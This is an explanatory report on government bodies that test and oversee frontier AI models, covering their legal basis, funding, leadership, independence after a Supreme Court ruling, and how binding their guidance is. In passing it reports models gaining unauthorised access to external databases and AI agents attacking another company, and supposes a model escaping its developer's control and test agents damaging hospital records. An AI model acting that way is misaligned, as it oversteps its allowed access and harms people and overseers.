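# Government Bodies for Frontier AI: Their Power to Issue Guidance and Who Holds Them to Account

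## What a frontier AI body is and what its guidance does

A frontier AI body is a government office, institute, board or agency whose main task is to evaluate or oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first two, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The European Union and the state of New York have since added their own. These bodies test models, advise ministers and publish documents that recommend how developers should test, secure and release what they build. They can publish these documents without approval from a legislature or standards committee. Few of the bodies can order a developer to do anything, but a developer may still follow their recommendations closely, for example because its customers expect it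 to or because a court might one day ask why it did not. Whether this gives officials a power over policy that belongs to someone else depends on the kind of document and on what else the body can do.

### Models, rules and standards

Frontier AI is awkward to legislate for because the most advanced models change quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, counted Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025. Little more than a year later, the models that worried the US government were Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Laws therefore usually identify frontier models by criteria that officials can count or test: the computing power used to train them, their developer's revenue, or their measured capabilities. The final text of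 New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It reserves its heavier duties for developers with yearly revenues above $500 million.

Guidance is a document in which a public body sets out how it interprets the law or what it recommends. It does not by itself bind anyone. In AI 800-3, for instance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues that evaluations of language models are statistically sounder when evaluators state the statistical model they use to analyse the results, but an evaluator who ignores this advice breaks no law. A binding rule is a regulation that a body makes under a power given by statute, and the state can punish those who break it. If New York's new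 office required developers to send it their safety frameworks (published documents explaining how they assess and reduce severe risks), that would be a binding rule.

American federal agencies usually cannot issue such a rule quickly. The Administrative Procedure Act requires most of them to go through notice and comment and lets courts review the result, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. In notice and comment, an agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and answers them before the rule takes effect. An agency that wanted incident reports from AI developers would have to take comments from the developers and their critics before requiring them. The Act exempts general statements of policy and interpretations of existing law from this procedure, which is a large part of why guidance is quick.

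A government body's binding rules rest on delegation, in which a legislature transfers part of its rulemaking power to the body. The New York legislature itself set the 72-hour deadline for developers to report a critical safety incident, but it delegated to the new office the decision on whether developers must also publish information after the incident.

Consensus standards come from outside government. They are technical standards that an open committee adopts only after reaching general agreement and addressing objections. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Standards organisations run these committees. One is CEN-CENELEC, whose committees write the European standards meant to support the EU's AI Act.

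In practice, guidance can work almost like a rule. The RAISE Act requires large developers to submit summaries of certain risk assessments every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has specified in guidance that each summary is due within 30 days of the quarter's end. Although officials set this deadline rather than the Act, few compliance departments are likely to test whether filing on day 40 would break the law. Another provision goes further by letting the office make nonbinding federal guidance enforceable in New York. The office may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting as equivalent to the state's own requirements, and a developer that chooses to follow the document then violates the Act if it falls short of it.

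### Four jobs

A frontier AI body may test models, advise government, publish guidance, and make or enforce rules. Existing bodies combine these jobs in different ways.

CAISI sits inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 it had a new official name, and its tasks appear on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates capabilities that may endanger national security, works out evaluation methods with other agencies, and helps to write guidelines and best practices. Rule-making is not on the list. Nor does anyone in the federal government or at the AI companies have a legal duty to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. Even the publishing has faltered. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI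 from releasing its model assessments, and the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. (NIST's page did still display, late that month, an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.)

UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, yet it seems to have more influence than CAISI. Its work feeds into regulatory regimes, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and, by Transformer's count, none that CAISI found. So a designer can infer little about a body's influence from its lack of formal power.

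The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes nearest to holding all four jobs. It oversees a code of practice for general-purpose models, and the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate such models and fine their developers. Binding law still needs guidance to explain what its terms cover. For example, the Act obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Office. OpenAI filed no report after a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

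New York has split the jobs among several bodies. Its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within DFS, will be able to make rules once the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, also describes this rulemaking power. DIGIT will be able to fine developers that fail to file a disclosure statement, while the attorney general pursues the larger penalties. The office is very new, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported the appointment of its first full-time employee only in September 2026. A new research centre at Binghamton University will do the testing and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, will also help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The centre can study only what companies disclose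 publicly, a gap that Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* identifies.

California's Department of Technology is an ordinary state department and hardly a frontier AI body. Its one relevant task under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, is to recommend each year whether the legislature should change the law's definitions, including that of "frontier model". The state's emergency services office receives incident reports, and the attorney general enforces the law.

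| Body | Tests models | Advises government | Publishes guidance | Makes or enforces rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK AISI | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly research and methods | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, within the Commission | Yes | Enforces the AI Act; the Commission can fine |
| New York's DIGIT | No; a university centre does | Yearly report from 2028 | Yes, through DFS | Both, from January 2027 |
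| California's Department of Technology | No | Yearly, on definitions, from 2027 | None for developers under SB 53 | No |

In the United States, the institutions with legal power over AI developers are different from those with the practical skill to test their models. Guidance is one of the few ways the testing institutions can pass their expertise to the ones with legal power.

### Why legislatures turn to guidance

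The usual argument for guidance is speed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the Act will not bind developers until January 2027, about nineteen months and several generations of models later. Numerical thresholds in a statute go out of date especially quickly. When the federal government adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for an earlier reporting scheme, that figure was just above the largest model then in use, so it excluded every system in operation, as the AI Now Institute observed. The RAISE Act uses the same number. DIGIT may recommend a different one, but its power is to implement the Act, so changing the definition would presumably take another vote in the legislature. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to plan for such revisions, including replacing computing power with another measure if it stops being useful.

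People who can write good technical rules are also scarce. CAISI is small, but it employs Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer describes its staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington. No legislative committee could easily assemble a similar team. Guidance lets these experts publish what they know without waiting for a bill.

What they know may turn out to be wrong. Bommasani and colleagues write that AI evaluation lacks rigorous science, and the testing of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, is an example. Sayash Kapoor, who studies such tests, described to the Associated Press an agent that books a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the final booking was correct, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way. If a legislature had prescribed that method, developers would have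 to follow it until the law was amended, whereas an office can withdraw a bad recommendation in an afternoon.

Another reason is political. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill whose liability provisions had been especially controversial, and state legislators then turned towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Transparency laws require developers to publish a safety framework but do not specify what a good one contains.

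None of this shows that guidance should replace legislation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey agrees that the technology moves faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. The AI Now Institute wants binding rules and treats voluntary guidance as a useful supplement in a fast-moving field. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early governance choices tend to stick because later ones build on them. This applies to guidance too, because a recommendation that is easy to withdraw on paper is harder to undo once companies have organised their testing around it.

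### Two objections and a worry on the other side

One objection to these bodies is that guidance lets officials make policy decisions that elected legislators should make. Much of what looks technical involves a choice between interests. CAISI's instructions are to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These priorities may be sensible, but they put some harms ahead of others. The executive branch chose them, and Congress has not written CAISI's responsibilities into law, so a member of Congress who wanted different priorities would have no existing provision to amend. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration's wider framing of model safety as a matter of national security overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

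Distance from the legislature also does not make a body independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers fear that its findings will be altered or muted, while others think the connection could bring it prominence and money. Still, the objection is stronger against some documents than others. A list of testing priorities binds only the body that does the testing, but a recommendation can govern firms that had no say in it if a statute, a regulator or a large customer adopts it.

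The other objection is that official guidance can displace the work of standards organisations. A standards committee must deal with every objection, so it will usually take longer than a government office that need not. If the office publishes first, developers may build their procedures around its text, leaving the committee to copy or contradict it. Those who would have been heard in the committee, such as smaller firms and foreign experts, then lose influence, though nobody decided that they should. The RAISE Act leaves room for this. It requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry consensus best practices", but it does not rank these sources, and an official guideline is an obvious choice for a developer that needs something to cite. CAISI is in an odd position because it is supposed both to develop guidelines and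 to help industry develop voluntary standards. The objection is weakest where no consensus standard exists. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, so for now official guidance on that subject would displace little.

A worry that counts against both objections is that without a public body, developers will write their own rules, as they already do to a considerable extent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus among American states on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so New York's penalties for a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" enforce whatever the developer chose to promise, and a vague promise is easier to keep. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies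 for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will monitor them. The companies may hire outside evaluators, but they can also limit the evaluators' access or do without them.

A public body only partly addresses this worry, because the industry may come to dominate the body. The AI Now Institute points to the US Food and Drug Administration, which by one estimate from 2022 drew 65 percent of its funding from fees paid by the companies whose products it reviews, and which negotiates with them over how it will use the money. Developers will also fund New York's office, according to its legislative sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. However, the RAISE Act has DFS assess each developer's share and does not provide for negotiation over how the office uses the money.

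## Founding the body: legal basis, location, leadership and money

Before a frontier AI body publishes anything, its founders decide its legal basis, which department houses it, who can appoint and dismiss its head, and who funds it. These choices partly determine how well it can stand up to the companies it tests and the politicians above it. The fullest evidence on all four comes from CAISI, largely because so much went wrong there in 2026.

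### Legal basis

CAISI began without a statute of its own. In late 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and Vice President Harris announced an AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Leading developers then voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The second Trump administration kept the institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. A year later it still had no formal authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

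Paul Winfree, who had directed budget policy in the first Trump White House, argued in 2024 that the institute was unlawful. His National Review article, *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, complained that Congress had neither created the institute nor appropriated money for it. He wrote that the administration had diverted $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology, and that the institute also appeared to be benefiting from $337 million meant for rural broadband. The large technology companies were asking Congress to write the institute into law, which Winfree called classic regulatory capture.

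The claim that the institute could not lawfully exist is weak. An office inside an agency needs legal authority for what it does, and NIST already had a good deal of it. Section 22A of the NIST Act, which Congress added through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, directs NIST to advance AI standards and guidelines and to support the development of voluntary ones. A bill to give CAISI its own statute seems to rest on the same reading. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the centre's director to avoid needless duplication of NIST's work under section 22A. That instruction makes sense only if NIST may already do such work. The mandate covers testing models by agreement and publishing advice, but not ordering a company to hand over a model. An executive order could authorise that only if another statute already gave the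 government the power.

Winfree has a stronger case about the money. Whether a fund for technology upgrades may pay for an office that writes AI guidelines depends on the fund's own terms, not on the office's mandate. Transformer describes $10 million from the same fund as a loan spread over two years, which sounds less like a diversion but is still an odd way to pay for a permanent office. Other parts of the complaint are out of date. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), so it is no longer true that Congress has never voted the centre any money. And $337 million is more than twenty times what CAISI had to spend in 2026, so if the broadband money did go to AI policy, very little of it can have stayed with the centre.

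Winfree's remedy also seems inconsistent with his complaint. If the problem is a missing statute, Congress could fix it by passing one, but he urged it not to. He argued that an agency that owed its statute to lobbying would have no independence from the lobbyists. The companies have remained keen on the centre, and by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more money and support. A developer can have a legitimate reason to want a competent government tester, since a good result is worth more when it comes from a laboratory that customers trust. But a designer who takes Winfree's worry seriously would look at what the tester may publish about its supporters' products, and the bills before Congress are not reassuring on that point.

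Britain's institute has no statute either. It is part of a government department, and British ministers can set up a unit within a department without legislation, so long as Parliament votes the department's money. Winfree's objection therefore has little force there. But ministers can also change the institute as easily as they created it. They did not need a vote to replace "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. Even without a statute, the institute has worked with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, as Transformer reports.

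A body that only tests and advises therefore does not need a statute in either country. The argument for having one is that it makes the body harder to silence or dismantle, which can be tested against what happened to CAISI.

### What CAISI lost, and what a statute would have saved

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would act as head, and by early November the centre still had no permanent director. Earlier, in May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website describing the centre's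 testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. The halt to publishing followed in June, and members of Congress began to ask about it in August, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

CAISI kept testing models throughout, but its results seem to have had little influence. In June, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market. CAISI had apparently tested the model only days before, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on its technical capabilities. Yet Transformer's account of the decision is mostly about the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that the month's executive order on voluntary model review likewise assigned the design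 of a classified benchmarking process to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency.

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is the most modest of the proposals to establish the centre in statute. It is sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST to evaluate models under voluntary agreements, study security weaknesses and help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards and guidelines. It explicitly states that it gives the director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. Transformer argues that a statute of this kind would help insulate the centre from political influence, but the bill's text only partly supports that claim.

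The bill would require the Commerce Secretary, acting through an under secretary, to appoint the director within three months of enactment. It sets no term of office and no limit on dismissal, so under the bill the White House could still have pressed the Secretary to dismiss Burns just as quickly. The three-month deadline also might not apply to later vacancies.

The bill would not require publication either. A provision headed "Optional publication" lets the director release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", so the director could keep every assessment private. The Secretary can also dismiss the director at any time, which makes the director unlikely to publish against the Secretary's wishes. The bill would not require the centre to list its agreements with developers. A drafter who wanted to prevent a repeat of May and June would add a duty to publish, with a deadline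 and grounds for withholding sensitive details.

The bill is stronger on influence. The director would have a seat in any interagency process on AI policy convened by the President's executive office, so officials could no longer settle a question like the Mythos restrictions in a formal process without the centre present. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council. However, the other participants might not listen, and the decisions may be made in informal meetings.

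A statutory basis protects an office most clearly against abolition. An administration can close or rename an office that exists only by executive decision, but Congress would have to pass a new law to close one that a statute requires. Under the bill, this protection would last only five years, because the section creating the centre would then expire. The Secretary would also have to send two congressional committees a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps.

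Under the bill, information that a developer gives the centre could not become public without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. There is a good reason for this protection, because testing is voluntary and few companies would hand over evidence that could be used against them. But it would also stop a regulator such as New York's office from acting on a dangerous weakness that CAISI had learned about from the company. The centre could still use what it learned to write general advice, so the clause would push it towards sharing its knowledge mainly through guidance.

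### Location

NIST is in some ways a suitable place for a testing body. It is a measurement agency with established procedures for reviewing what its laboratories publish, and H.R. 9363 would apply those procedures to the centre. It does not regulate industry, which probably makes developers more willing to hand over a model. The drawback is CAISI's low rank. Its head reports to NIST's director, who reports to the Commerce Secretary, and most of the people who decided what to do about Mythos were outside that chain or above it.

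Several of these proposals come from a larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, under a director whom the Secretary appoints, according to a summary from Trahan's office. The centre would write voluntary guidelines and license private auditors of frontier models. The 269-page draft also included a three-year ban on state laws regulating model development. Transformer reports that this ban was too broad for most Democrats and all but ended the draft's chances in the present Congress, so its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

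H.R. 9363 is more tentative. Transformer describes it as calling for a study into moving the centre out of NIST, but under the committee's text the Secretary "may" conduct one and does not have to. The study would compare transferring the centre to another Commerce agency with making it a separate agency within the department. If the Secretary carried it out, two congressional committees would receive it within 30 days.

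Some members of the Science Committee have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with the work of an office that may have to report that a profitable product is dangerous. Energy has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, while War and State have expertise in military use and diplomacy respectively. But each move would create its own conflict. In June the President directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, which makes the War Department poorly placed to judge whether a model is safe enough to use. Commerce also administers the export controls that took Mythos and Fable off the market, so leaving the department would distance the testing office from one of the few legal powers the federal government has used against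 a frontier model.

The administration, by contrast, planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information that CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed in October. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where officials make AI decisions.

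This diagnosis is hard to fault, given how little CAISI's tests mattered in June. Britain offers another way to achieve the same aim. UK AISI has stayed in its department, but its findings can reach the centre of government because its people have ties elsewhere in government. In September 2025 it appointed as interim director a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency. The American plan would put CAISI's senior officials directly under political appointees while CAISI has no permanent head to speak for it. That would add to the fear that someone will mute its findings.

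### The head of the office

The FRONTIER Act would create a far more powerful post than any described so far. Unlike the office in H.R. 9363, this one would regulate. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would make rules for developers, receive their incident reports, and license the verifiers who check the largest developers. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as co-sponsors. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as an outgrowth of the Great American AI Act framework.

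In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, this office rests entirely on one line in the definitions, which describes the Under Secretary as an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". Under secretaries at Commerce ordinarily need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote, but this one would need neither. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* covers the bill's nine sections but lists none that sets up or funds an office, and it does not mention CAISI. If the bill passed in that form, the government might have CAISI, which has the expertise to test models, and a separate office that regulates them, with no stated connection between the two.

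Appointing the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation saves time. The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of regulations, and a confirmation could use up much of that period. But the Senate would lose the chance to question the person who will write those regulations before the work starts. A senator who thinks guidance and technical rules hide policy choices would probably want to ask about those choices.

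The shortcut may also carry a legal risk. The Constitution lets Congress leave the appointment of "inferior officers" to the head of a department. These officers have limited executive authority and work under a superior who answers to the President. An Under Secretary who writes rules for the whole frontier AI industry seems to have too much authority to qualify, although close supervision by the Commerce Secretary might satisfy a court. A developer that disliked one of the rules could challenge it by arguing that the Under Secretary was not validly appointed.

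None of the bills has become law, and the FRONTIER Act's text is changing. The bill, now H.R. 9925, was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had hoped for a committee vote that month. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed will lapse in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers, and will have to be reintroduced.

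| Design | Status in early December 2026 | Home | Head | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI as it stands | No statute of its own | NIST | NIST's director, acting | Up to $10m appropriated for fiscal 2026, plus a loan |
| H.R. 9363 | Approved in committee in June | NIST | Director; the Commerce Secretary appoints | $20m a year authorised, 2027–2032 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce, outside NIST | Director; the Commerce Secretary appoints | $100m a year authorised, 2027–2029 |
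| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced, under revision | Commerce | Under Secretary; the Commerce Secretary appoints | None listed in the sponsors' summary |

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the last century, Congress's standard way to keep an agency at a distance from the President was to put it under a commission of several members whom the President could dismiss only for cause, usually meaning inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), but overruled that case by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The decision removed the statutory protection of Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom President Trump had dismissed.

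Chief Justice Roberts starts from Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive power" in one President. He reasons that any officer who uses some of that power is using the President's, and must therefore answer to the President under threat of dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the sentence that matters most for a new agency: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power." Making rules about private conduct, judging cases in-house and suing in the government's name all count as exercising executive power.

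An office like the FRONTIER Act's is clearly on the executive side of that line. Even if Congress replaced the one Under Secretary with five commissioners, gave them seven-year terms and barred the President from dismissing them without cause, the President could very likely do so anyway.

The law is less clear for a body that only tests models and gives advice. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Roberts acknowledged that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power". CAISI enforces no mandate, since developers work with it by agreement. So Congress might still be able to protect the members of a testing board from dismissal, but it could not count on this. Before *Slaughter* the Court recognised an exception for expert commissions without substantial executive power, but the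 exception came from *Humphrey's Executor*, and the Court has now overruled whatever remained of that decision. It also declined to define the limits of executive power. In *Trump v. Cook*, a separate ruling on the same day, the Court kept the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of what it called the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", but an AI agency founded in 2027 would have no such tradition.

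The Court did not decide whether the President can directly dismiss inferior officers whom a department head has appointed, and older cases had let Congress limit the removal of some of them. A director of CAISI might be one of these officers. But a President who cannot dismiss the director directly can still tell the Commerce Secretary, whom the President can dismiss at will, to do it. The open question would therefore have made no practical difference to Burns unless Congress had written a limit on dismissal into the statute and the courts had upheld it.

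The majority regarded presidential control as a form of accountability. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, from a group that welcomed the decision, quotes Roberts's view that officers remain accountable to the President, who can dismiss them, and the President to the people. This is a serious reply to the charge that a frontier AI body would set standards without answering to anyone, because after *Slaughter* the head of a federal body with rulemaking power will answer to an elected President. But voters choose a President for many reasons, and few will ever know that an official shelved a test report. Presidential control also does little to help Congress get its own priorities followed or to let the public read the results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center raised the public's interest with the Associated Press, saying that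 officials should explain such decisions in public and were not doing so.

Congress still has some ways to limit what a President can do with the agency. It can require Senate confirmation for inferior officers as well as senior ones. Roberts accepted the Senate's role even as he wrote that Congress may not "saddle" a President with people "with whom he cannot work". Congress can also set procedures, such as notice and comment, and the Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules. If several people run the agency, Congress can require a quorum before it acts, or a supermajority that needs at least one vote from the minority party. All these requirements work by making it harder to act. If the Senate left two seats empty and the board could not meet as a result, it might be unable to respond to an urgent report that a model had escaped its developer's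 control.

Justice Gorsuch, agreeing with the majority, wrote that Congress gave the old commissions broad powers on the understanding that they would be independent, and that it may now want some of those powers back. But a President would probably veto a bill withdrawing them, so Congress would need a veto-proof majority. Congress would face the same problem with any powers it gave an AI agency in 2027. That is a reason to start with narrow powers, since Congress can give a President more authority later much more easily than it can take it away.

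The ruling concerns the federal executive. State law still determines who may dismiss the head of New York's DIGIT, and Britain's arrangements never depended on protection from ministers.

### Money

CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, by Transformer's count, made up of $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of the two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Both ratios imply a British figure between $80 million and $90 million a year. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, yet it spends a small fraction of what Britain does on examining their models. UK AISI's success in finding vulnerabilities that CAISI did not report may be due as much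 to its larger budget as to its legal status.

Annual appropriations make an office accountable but also timid, because legislators can regularly object to what it has published and cut its budget if they dislike its response. A loan makes the office less accountable and more timid, because the money runs out whether the office has done well or badly. Fees from developers, as in New York, would be steadier but would bring back the risk of capture.

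H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year. An authorisation only permits spending, and a separate appropriations law must provide the money, so Congress could write the centre into law and still give it only its present $10 million. Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient" for the duties in his bill. Accounts differ on why the figure stayed at $20 million. Transformer's sources said a procedural rule, tied to a ceiling from the House Appropriations Committee, stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call reports that Obernolte did offer an amendment for $100 million, the sum in the Great American AI Act draft, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Funding of $100 million would put the centre slightly ahead of UK AISI.

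More money would help only if the centre could hire with it. H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the level of the vice president's salary, which is generous for a government scientist but modest for a senior researcher at a frontier developer. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew it as well. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no hiring powers. The Act's Under Secretary would have to find staff, and the money to pay them, during the 180 days allowed for issuing regulations. If the office missed that deadline, developers would probably ask it what the regulations would require, and its informal answers would be their only guidance.

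## Deciding how binding the guidance will be

Once an office exists, its founders have to decide what happens to a developer that ignores its guidance. A legislature's options range from requiring developers to read the guidance to fining them for every day they disobey it.

Suppose a frontier AI body recommends that developers cut AI agents off from the internet while testing them. There is good reason to do so, since models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is implementing SB 53. But suppose one large developer leaves its agents online because it believes this makes its tests more realistic. The state's options then depend on which of six levels of legal force the recommendation has.

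### Six levels of force

At the lowest level, the recommendation is only advice. The state can take no legal action against the developer for ignoring it, though officials who know about the connected agents can criticise the company in public. CAISI's publications are also only advice unless another law adopts them.

A developer can still make advice enforceable by promising to follow it. Under the final text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes. If this developer's framework promised to isolate agents during tests, the state's attorney general could sue it for leaving the agents online and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine,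 describes the fines as starting at $1 million, but the Act makes that the maximum for a first violation.) A materially false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk carries the same penalties. A developer that makes no promises or claims about its test agents can't be penalized on either ground, so its lawyers may well advise it to leave the subject out of the framework.

A duty to consider the guidance is slightly stronger. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that year, would have required developers to "consider industry best practices and applicable guidance" from several named bodies, including the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and a state agency. The developer in the example could comply by having its engineers read the recommendation, discuss it and record why they rejected it, and would break the law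 only if it never looked at the document.

California's attorney general could then have asked a court for an injunction, which would presumably have ordered the company to consider the advice but not to follow it. A civil penalty was available only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. It would be hard to prove that failing to read a document had caused any of these. With that proof, the penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered. The duty is useful mainly because it creates a record. If the connected agents later did damage, the engineers' memo would show that the company had known about the risk and accepted it.

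A follow-or-explain law would require the developer to follow the guidance or explain publicly why it does not. The RAISE Act comes close by making large developers explain how they incorporate standards and best practices, but it does not name the documents or require a reason for each one the developer rejects. A full follow-or-explain law would name the recommendation on test agents, and the developer would have to state publicly that its agents stay online and explain why. The state could penalise the developer for publishing nothing, but it could not act on a weak reason, such as a paragraph of boilerplate, unless the law also let someone judge the reasons. The RAISE Act also lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, and a security team would probably want to remove a description of how test agents connect to the internet. The developer would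 still have to justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

Guidance can also serve as evidence of reasonable care in court. Suppose the agents use their connection to damage a hospital's records system, and the hospital sues. California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to a committee analysis of SB 1047 (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024). The hospital's lawyers could present the recommendation as a description of what a careful developer does. The developer could respond with its reasons for not following it, and a jury would decide between them. New York's RAISE Act would not prevent such a case. It gives private parties no right to sue under the Act itself, but it leaves their other legal remedies intact.

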